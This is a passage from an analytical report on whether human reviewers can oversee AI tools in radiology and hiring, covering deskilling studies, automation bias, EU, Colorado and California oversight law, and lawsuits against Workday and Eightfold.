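*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and two further measures showed no statistically significant fall. The objection based on the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy is weak, because that number still dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. This is about a fifth, the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate, only less certain. The objection based on advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, is stronger. Their number stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so any extra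 misses were probably among less serious growths.

### Studies that took the AI away

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

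| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once they stop using AI. This is plausible, but the trial can't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall to about 23%. The trial also would not have detected a decline in finding growths under 5 mm, and averaging over several months could have hidden a dip of a few weeks.

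The closest evidence from radiology is a study of chest CT scans, *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). It followed three senior radiologists who stopped using AI to find lung nodules after about 26 months. Each reread scans they had reported before AI arrived, 980 in all, first just after stopping and again after three months without AI. They had originally reported a nodule on 37.8% of the scans, and did so on 26.5% in the first rereading and 43.2% in the second.

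The original reports came from ordinary clinical work, but the radiologists did both rereadings from the images alone, so the first fall could partly reflect the different setting. The rise between the two rereadings is more informative because the conditions were the same, but the number of nodules reported rose past the original level, which regaining a lost skill would not explain. The radiologists may have remembered some scans or become more willing to report small spots. The study also had no independent record of which nodules were real. Most of the change was in nodules of 5 mm or less, which are usually harmless, so reporting fewer of them need not mean worse care.

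Stronger evidence may come from radiologists who diagnose blood clots in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) announces an analysis of their skill that uses the staggered introduction of AI and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. This should separate the effect of AI from other changes over time better than a before-and-after comparison.

### Trainees who learn with AI

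Some studies have found that AI helps people learn. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with AI then scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In two studies covered by *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, training with AI made medical students better at spotting hip fractures on x-rays but made no significant difference to how well they read chest x-rays. The hip group practised on 100 cases and the chest group on 15, which may partly explain why the results differed.

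Training with AI may also help doctors when they later work without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better. Six people are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

Most of these results come from exercises designed to teach, and a busy hospital may use AI differently. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026), Annemiek Snoeckx of Antwerp University Hospital warns that trainees who once learned by finding abnormalities and getting feedback may instead confirm the AI's answer and move on. This matters because, on Bainbridge's account, working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on the results. A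 trainee who commits to an answer and then learns it was wrong gets both, whether the correction comes from an AI or a teacher, but one who sees the AI's answer first may get neither. Trainee recruiters get no such feedback on the applicants they reject.

Leaving normal images to AI could also deprive radiologists of part of their training. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* reports a concern that radiologists who do this with mammograms may become less familiar with what normal looks like. If a programme let software alone read the share of examinations it tagged as normal in the German screening study, trainees would see fewer than half as many mammograms, and those would be harder on average. Trainees might then need more supervised practice than their predecessors.

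Mis-skilling is harder to notice than a general loss of ability. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify samples in a simulated medical task with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When the AI stopped giving advice, the participants kept making the same errors. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning that the AI could be wrong reduced this effect. The experiments were short and used an invented task, so they do not show whether trained radiologists would learn an AI's errors or how long the habit would last.

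Even a small amount of mis-skilling could defeat the purpose of review. In Langlotz's example, the AI misses five nodules in 100, and a radiologist whose misses are unrelated to the AI's finds 90% of those five. If she has learned from the AI to treat that kind of nodule as normal, she will find none of them. An ordinary test of her reading would hardly reveal the change, because she still finds 90% of the other 95 nodules, so her overall sensitivity drops only from 90% to 85.5%.

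### Working without the system

When many staff lose skill, the whole organisation has a problem if the AI becomes unavailable. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, says cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems could cause this. In the CT study, the radiologists reported the fewest nodules just after they stopped using AI. If that dip was a real loss of skill, radiologists would be at their worst throughout an outage of a few days.

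Hospital staff interviewed for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) described becoming less sharp at manual planning and quality checks after AI took over much of the work. When they discussed slowing down to preserve these skills, an administrator replied that it would be hard to win support for this when "we're 15% faster". Another participant asked, "what happens when the AI fails and we've forgotten how to think?" These are impressions rather than measurements, but they show why a hospital may not act. It notices the time saved immediately but may not discover the harm from lost skills until the AI fails.

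Lack of capacity can do as much damage as lack of skill. Suppose a radiology department receives 500 examinations a day and can read 520 with AI but only 400 without it. After ten days without AI, it has a backlog of 1,000. When the AI returns, the department can read only 20 more examinations a day than it receives, so it needs 50 days to catch up. A department that has used all the time saved by AI to cut staff or take on more patients has little spare capacity to clear a backlog.

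Recruiters can do without the AI more easily, but applicants would lose out. At two minutes each, reading all 10,000 applications in the ICO's example would take 333 hours, or about nine weeks for one full-time recruiter. The company could instead postpone hiring, or pick 1,000 applications at random and read only those. It would probably still fill its 100 places, but the other 9,000 applicants would be rejected regardless of merit. Its staff would also need the skill to judge the 1,000 applications themselves, which at least one recruiter who spoke to Surati and colleagues feared losing.

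### Which skills a reviewer still needs

Some lost skills may not matter. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and focus more on other things. An endoscopist might put less effort into watching for polyps and more into exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They compare this with the use of calculators and autopilot, and argue that it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is absent or misleading. The Polish results offer little support for this view, since detection was no higher with AI than before it arrived, though that comparison has the weaknesses already described.

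Losing a skill to AI is comparable to losing long division to calculators only where nobody relies on a person to catch the machine's errors. People rarely need to check a calculator's long division by hand, and few do. A hospital or employer that relies on a reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes cannot treat the skill of finding them as obsolete.

One philosophical argument for accepting the loss of this skill is that if an AI is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right more often by adopting its answer than by mixing it with your own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) rejects fully replacing human judgement, partly because experts who always defer may lose the ability to challenge the AI. It proposes instead that experts defer by default, but hold back when the case lies outside the AI's tested domain, the AI shows bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source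 disagrees, or the expert has evidence the AI probably did not consider.

Lange expects this rule to keep experts engaged and so preserve their skill, which seems optimistic for routine work. If the four exceptions are rare, a radiologist who follows the rule will accept the AI's answer in nearly every case and get little practice at reading images herself. She also needs some of that skill to recognise the exceptions, because she has to know what ordinary images look like to spot an unusual one.

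The skills a reviewer needs depend on which errors the organisation expects her to catch. She can dismiss a false alarm if she can judge the spot the AI has marked, but to catch an abnormality the AI missed, she must search the whole image and know the range of normal appearances. With AI assistance, these are the skills she has least reason to practise. A hospital that no longer expects most of its radiologists to catch misses could let their search skills fade, provided it says so openly and keeps enough people in practice to audit the software and take over when it fails.

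Pesapane lists nine skills for radiologists who work with AI and remarks that none is about finding the cancer. They include asking which patients and equipment the training data came from, knowing that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, and keeping a record of disagreements with the AI. These skills would help a radiologist understand how the AI fails, which is necessary for control. But they can't replace the ability to find a cancer unaided. The first skill on the list, forming a reading before looking at the AI's output, is useful only if the radiologist has that ability. For recruiters, the equivalent is the ability to judge an application against the needs of the job and explain, without a score, why the person does or does not suit it.

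## Legal duties to keep a human in the decision, and who answers for errors

A reviewer who can still judge a medical image or a job application also needs enough time and information to do so, and the authority to act on that judgement. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require hospitals and employers to provide some of these. Most of the new duties have not yet taken effect, and they differ in how much the reviewer must do.

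### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU)'s AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main oversight duties to systems it classes as *high-risk*. An annex to the Act includes recruitment tools intended to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. A tool can be excluded if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work. Tools that score applicants do this, so few screening tools are likely to be excluded.

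An AI system is high-risk if certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess it, or the product it is a safety component of, before sale. The EU's medical device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs a diagnosis. The high-risk class therefore includes tools that only mark x-rays as well as those certified to report x-rays without a human.

Article 14 of the Act requires *providers*, the companies that develop these systems, to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help that person stay aware of automation bias.

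Article 26 applies to *deployers*, such as the hospital or employer that uses the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

These duties go well beyond formal authority. Knowing a tool's limits should help a reviewer notice its errors, and knowing about automation bias might help her overrule the tool. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch and no minimum time per case. An employer could train its recruiters, give them full authority and still expect each to review several hundred applications a day. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but no court can rule on this until the duties apply.

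Article 14 is also one-sided, because it mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. The 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI less than a third of the weight they gave their own reading. If a provider complied with Article 14 by attaching a warning to every output, radiologists like these might discount good advice from the AI even more.

The Act also doesn't require a person to look at every output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. Article 14 therefore doesn't appear to rule out autonomous reporting if people monitor the system and can stop it.

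None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for recruitment tools and August 2027 for medical devices, but the EU has postponed them. The law that did so, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, VdA, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, which include medical devices.

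The Act as passed in 2024 also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. Systems for public authorities had a later deadline. If this exemption carries over to the new dates, a private employer that buys a screening tool in 2027 might use it for years without being subject to the Act's oversight duties.

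### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law authorises them. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

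Organisations can try to avoid a rule limited to "solely" automated decisions by adding a reviewer who approves everything. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain rewrote its version of the rule in 2025 so that the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The manager described by the ICO, who only glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them, would probably fail that test despite her formal authority.

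In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the duty to keep a human in the decision even harder to avoid, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had produced the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because lenders decided whether to grant a loan.

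The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would leave a gap in people's protection. The agency would not have to explain the score because it would not count as having made a decision, and the lender could not explain it because the lender did not know how the agency had calculated it.

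Hiring often has the same structure, in which a vendor produces a score or label and an employer formally decides. The Court has not applied the ruling to a hiring tool, but the reasoning seems to fit. If the ruling applies, the vendor would need one of the legal grounds in Article 22 and could not avoid its duties by arguing that the recruiter made the decision. In a February 2025 judgment involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them.

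It may be hard to prove that a recruiter draws strongly on a score. Suppose a vendor recommends 200 of 500 applicants, and the recruiter interviews 120 of them (60%) but only three of the other 300 (1%). The recommendations seem to have largely determined who got an interview, but a recruiter who read all 500 applications without seeing them might have made similar choices if the tool was good at recognising suitable people. In the SCHUFA case, the referring German court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice did not say how often decisions must match scores to show strong reliance, or what evidence of independent judgement would be enough.

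In medicine, Article 22 matters most for autonomous reporting. A wrong "normal" report can delay treatment, which is arguably a significant effect. The rules are also stricter for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. When a radiologist signs an AI's draft, the hospital can say that a person decided, but the issue would again be how much she relied on the draft.

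### Colorado and California

No general US federal law requires a person to review an AI's hiring recommendation. Some states regulate AI in hiring without requiring review. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring and has prohibited uses that result in discrimination. Colorado and California go further and define what the human must do.

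Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's new privacy rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). California's governor also approved a separate law on workplace AI, SB 947, on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text.

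| | Colorado's law | California's privacy rules | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers hiring? | Yes | Yes | No, only discipline and dismissal |
| Applies when | AI materially influences the decision | AI replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The employer relies solely or primarily on AI |
| Human's role | Review after a rejection, if the applicant asks | Appeal or an alternative process, with exceptions | Corroborate the AI's output before the employer uses it |
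| Starts | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

The definition of "meaningful human review" in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* comes close to requiring practical control. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained in how to review it, and "not default to the system output". She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for a job applicant presumably means the application itself and not just a summary. She must also have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it.

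This reviewer comes in only after the employer has rejected someone, unlike the recruiter who confirms rejections in a batch. The employer must tell the applicant within 30 days what role the AI played, and the applicant can then ask for a review. The employer has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become a large exception for a company with 10,000 applicants. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights, so an applicant denied a review cannot sue under this law.

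A right that depends on a request will correct few errors if few people use it. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the tool left out 900 people, 40 of them suitable. If 5% of both the suitable and unsuitable people in that group asked for a review, the employer would conduct 45 reviews, and even a perfect reviewer would recover only two of the 40. Suitable applicants might be more likely to ask, which would improve the result, but most rejected applicants probably don't know whether the decision was a mistake.

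The law also exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. Many of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed used AI this way. An employer could therefore argue that the law does not cover a summary that leaves out an applicant's main qualification.

### When a reviewer agrees with the AI

Colorado's law covers an AI output only if it "materially influences" a decision, so regulators need a way to tell whether an output influenced a decision or only agreed with it. The state must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, in August 2026. Under the draft, for example,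 an employer that gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores would have to explain this to a rejected candidate.

A revised draft in October added a presumption that an output about a person influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and the decision was consistent with it, unless the employer can show otherwise. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption treats correlation as causation and penalises accuracy, because it also applies to a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. The presumption might also give employers less reason to have anyone review the output.

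Agreement is weak evidence of influence. If an AI and a reviewer were each right about 95% of applicants, and their errors were unrelated, they would agree about 90.5% of applicants (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) even if the reviewer never saw the AI's output. If she glanced at the output after making up her mind, the presumption would apply to about nine in ten of her decisions.

But the employer can rebut the presumption, and Crenshaw acknowledges that it can do so by showing that the reviewer independently reviewed substantial information. It seems reasonable to put this burden on the employer, because only the employer has records of how the reviewer worked. Crenshaw would prefer a test based on the reviewer's authority, understanding of the subject, independent review and ability to reject the output. A recruiter could have formal authority, including the ability to reject the output, without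 ever using it. Independent review is the part of the test that would distinguish a recruiter who judges applicants herself from one who follows the AI.

California's privacy rules take nearly the opposite approach to human review, applying only if the business uses the output without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that to count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiters meet this test is exempt from the rules. The exemption rewards real review, but also benefits an employer that merely claims its recruiters do it.

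Even an employer covered by the California rules may not have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. Neither is required for tools that it uses solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, if the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. This exception could cover many screening tools, although an employer that never checks the people it rejects would find it hard to show that its tool works.

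SB 947 has the most demanding rule about when a person must act, but it does not protect job applicants. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the output, and may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. In a lawsuit over such a decision, the employer must prove it complied. The penalty is $500 per violation.

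But "corroborate" may be a weak standard. The person can use other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses, but can also use the data behind the output. Someone who checks a warning about an employee's productivity against the faulty activity log that produced it will find that the two agree. This resembles the mistake of the radiologists who treated the AI's reading as independent evidence, although it came from the x-ray they had already seen. Someone asked to corroborate an output may also look harder for reasons to accept it than to doubt it.

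### The case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from several countries. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required meaningful human input.

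Green cites evidence that people are poor at judging an algorithm's advice. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably prevents this. Green therefore argues that a policy that depends on human oversight does not give the protection it promises. It still makes the algorithm seem acceptable, so a government can adopt a tool that it could not have justified without that oversight. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

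Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The agency would bear the burden of proof, whereas current policies are mostly based on the assumption that a reviewer will be effective.

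A hospital could meet much of this burden by testing its readers on images with known diagnoses, but an employer has no comparable data on the people it rejects. Under a strict version of Green's proposal, an employer could not rely on recruiters to catch wrongful rejections until it had interviewed some of the people its tool rejected. This requirement might be the proposal's greatest benefit in hiring, though employers would surely object to the cost.

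The proposal fits private organisations less well, because no democratic body approves an employer's software. A regulator could demand the evidence instead. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to this. They require the provider to show that people can oversee the system, but they do not require each employer to show that its recruiters actually correct errors.

There are also good reasons to keep requiring a human reviewer. Reviewers sometimes reduce an AI's errors, as the Danish recruiters did when they closed about a quarter of the gap between women's and men's chances. A person who complains about a decision needs someone with the power to change it, even if the reviewer would rarely have noticed the error unprompted. An applicant who asks for a review can point to the qualification that the summary left out, giving the reviewer information that a recruiter working through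 the original list did not have. A hospital or employer that must keep reviewers also has some staff who can take over when the system fails.

Green's criticism applies most strongly when an organisation treats the presence of a reviewer as proof that the tool is safe. A regulator could guard against this by requiring both a person who can change the decision and evidence of how often that person catches errors, and by refusing to count the reviewer as a safeguard without that evidence.

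### *Mobley v. Workday*

In hiring, the leading American case on who answers when oversight fails is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that the software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

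Workday denies that its software discriminated against anyone, and no court has found that it did. The company says its customers keep full control over hiring decisions and that its AI compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants. It also says the AI does not use or try to identify characteristics such as race, age or disability.

American discrimination law mainly applies to employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley needed a legal theory that would make a vendor liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected the theory that Workday was an "employment agency", because Mobley had not shown that it recruited people for employers. But she allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's software the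 task of rejecting applicants, which they had traditionally done themselves.

The judge distinguished this from supplying an ordinary tool. A spreadsheet company would not become an agent because an employer used its product to sort applicants by rules the employer had set. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but let the *disparate impact* claims go ahead. To win those, Mobley has to show that a practice put a protected group at a significant disadvantage, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

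In May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a *collective action* on age discrimination, which lets people with similar claims join the same case. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its system had not recommended. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, so very many people might be eligible. Certification at this stage requires only that the claims appear similar enough to justify notifying potential members, and does not indicate that the claims are true.

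In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to the dispute. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this "odd" because it seemed to mean that a company based in California would be subject to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. The court is still deciding which claims can proceed and has not yet heard evidence on whether the software disadvantaged anyone.

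The agent theory and Workday's defence both depend on who decides in practice. Workday looks more like the maker of a spreadsheet if recruiters read the applications and make up their own minds, but when they confirm the software's rejections in a batch, their formal authority is a poor defence for the vendor. Evidence of what recruiters do with recommendations, such as how many rejected applications they open and how often they reverse a rejection, could therefore be very important.

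Making vendors liable would also give them a reason to look for errors, some of which they are best able to find. Pymetrics, for example, held the data that revealed systemic rejection, which no single employer could have detected. Under the agent theory, the employer would remain liable too.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, are suing Eightfold AI in a January 2026 lawsuit that does not require them to prove discrimination. Eightfold supplies employers with software that scores candidates from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. The applicants' claims, which are unproven, are that Eightfold collects information about applicants from outside their applications and compiles it into reports that the applicants never see. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates have chosen to share or that its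 customers provide.

Kistler and Bhaumik argue that these reports are *consumer reports* under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Congress wrote this 1970 federal law for companies that gather information about people and sell it to others who make decisions about them, explicitly including employment decisions. If the act applies, an employer must tell applicants that it will obtain a report and must get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give that person a copy. The company that compiled the report must investigate any information the person disputes.

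This would give applicants a chance to correct errors before the decision. They know their own work history, so they can notice a missing degree or a job that belongs to someone with the same name, while a recruiter who sees only a score cannot. They also have much more reason than the recruiter to check. The right would help less when the facts are correct but the score is too low, because a prediction is hard to dispute. Colorado's law likewise lets people correct inaccurate personal data but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

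The theory depends on where the vendor gets its information. If a vendor only compares an application with a job posting, as Workday says its AI does, it is harder to argue that the vendor compiles reports on people as a background-check company does. So a win for Kistler and Bhaumik might not apply to every screening tool.

### The moral crumple zone

In these hiring cases, applicants are suing the vendor, and nobody is asking the individual recruiter to pay. A radiologist, however, signs her reports and patients can sue her for malpractice, so she may have to answer for an error that the AI made more likely.

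Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this problem and explains it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their panel had misled them. It showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and they thought it meant the valve had closed.

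A radiologist whose AI has marked a film as normal is in a somewhat similar position. She can still look at the film, which gives her more control than the operators had over the valve. But when the software missed a cancer, the Nottingham readers were far less likely to find it than when they read without the software. If a patient whose cancer was missed sued, the radiologist's name would be on the report, and the hospital could say it had kept a human in the loop.

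### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues recruited 1,334 adults online to act as jurors. Each read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality, either a brain bleed or cancer, and then said whether the radiologist had met her duty of care to the patient.

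The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions. In one, the radiologist had worked without AI. In the others, she had used an AI that either also missed the abnormality or flagged it. Some participants also read either that 1% of the scans the AI passed as normal were abnormal, or that half of the scans it flagged were normal. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

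| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed the radiologist more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality she missed than when she had worked without AI, by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. This may be fair, since the AI had shown her where to look and she had rejected its finding. When the AI had missed the abnormality too, participants blamed her about as often as if she had worked alone, and the small differences could easily be chance. Yet a reader can miss a cancer because the AI did not flag it. Elish's description best fits this case, where both missed the abnormality.

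In the brain bleed case, knowing the AI's error rate cut the share of participants who sided with the patient by 24.1 points when the AI had flagged the bleed, which removed the whole effect of the flag. In the cancer case, the share fell by only 5.6 points, which might be chance with about 135 people in each condition. A radiologist who has to defend an override would therefore want the court to hear how many false alarms the AI raises, but she can't count on this to protect her.

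The participants read a short description and answered alone, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end before they reach a jury. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a radiologist would lose a real case. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to the version they read.

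If radiologists expect juries to react this way, they have a reason to follow the AI's flags even when they disagree. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only five show disease. A radiologist who dismisses all 100 is right 95 times, but only the five patients whose disease she missed have a reason to sue her. She can protect herself by ordering a further test for everyone the AI flags, which gives her a strong personal reason not to use her formal authority to dismiss false alarms.

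### Claims against the maker of medical software

Patients may also be able to claim against the company that made the software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the patient has shown that it is likely.

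The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it does not cover a wrongly lost chance at a job. It may also fail some patients. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and software can miss a disease while working exactly as its maker promised. In the earlier example of autonomous reporting, the software wrongly cleared eight of 4,000 abnormal films, a rate the hospital had accepted when it chose the threshold. Those eight patients might struggle to show a defect, and no radiologist read their films, so they might have no one to claim against unless the law treats the hospital's choice of threshold as negligent.

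## Methods meant to keep human review effective

The law can require a hospital or an employer to appoint a competent reviewer with the authority to overrule the AI, but the reviewer may still miss errors. Some working methods might help her notice more errors or trust her own judgement, and others might help the organisation measure how many errors she misses.

### An unaided first reading

Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection against *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer one already has. The radiologist first searches the whole image without the AI's marks and records her impression, which should make her more likely to notice an abnormality that the AI has missed.

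*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of having reviewers record a provisional answer before they see the AI's predictions. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 x-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the image, and eight had to answer first. When the AI flagged a finding, the group that saw its predictions at once agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that answered first. The next table covers the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

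| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Reader right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Having readers answer before they saw the AI's output raised the correction rate from 62% to 66%, but it also raised the introduced-error rate from 4% to 6%. For an AI with accuracy a, the gain from extra corrections is 0.04(1 − a) and the loss from extra introduced errors is 0.02a. These are equal when a is two-thirds. On these figures, readers using an AI more accurate than that would make fewer errors if they saw its output immediately, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

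The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists similarly resisted AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. An unaided first reading may therefore reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance.

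Showing reviewers the AI's advice only after they make a first decision may not always reduce automation bias either. In the 2026 mammogram experiment led by Pesapane, researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the six radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards, they gave up a correct first reading in 61 of 180. These readers changed their minds far more readily than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because a one-category change is small.

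Advice that comes after the first reading can also help. The safety-net alerts in the German screening study appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination normal, and they led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They were rare enough that each one was a strong reason to look again. By contrast, the veterinary radiologists had to reconsider up to 33 findings on every image, most of which were absent.

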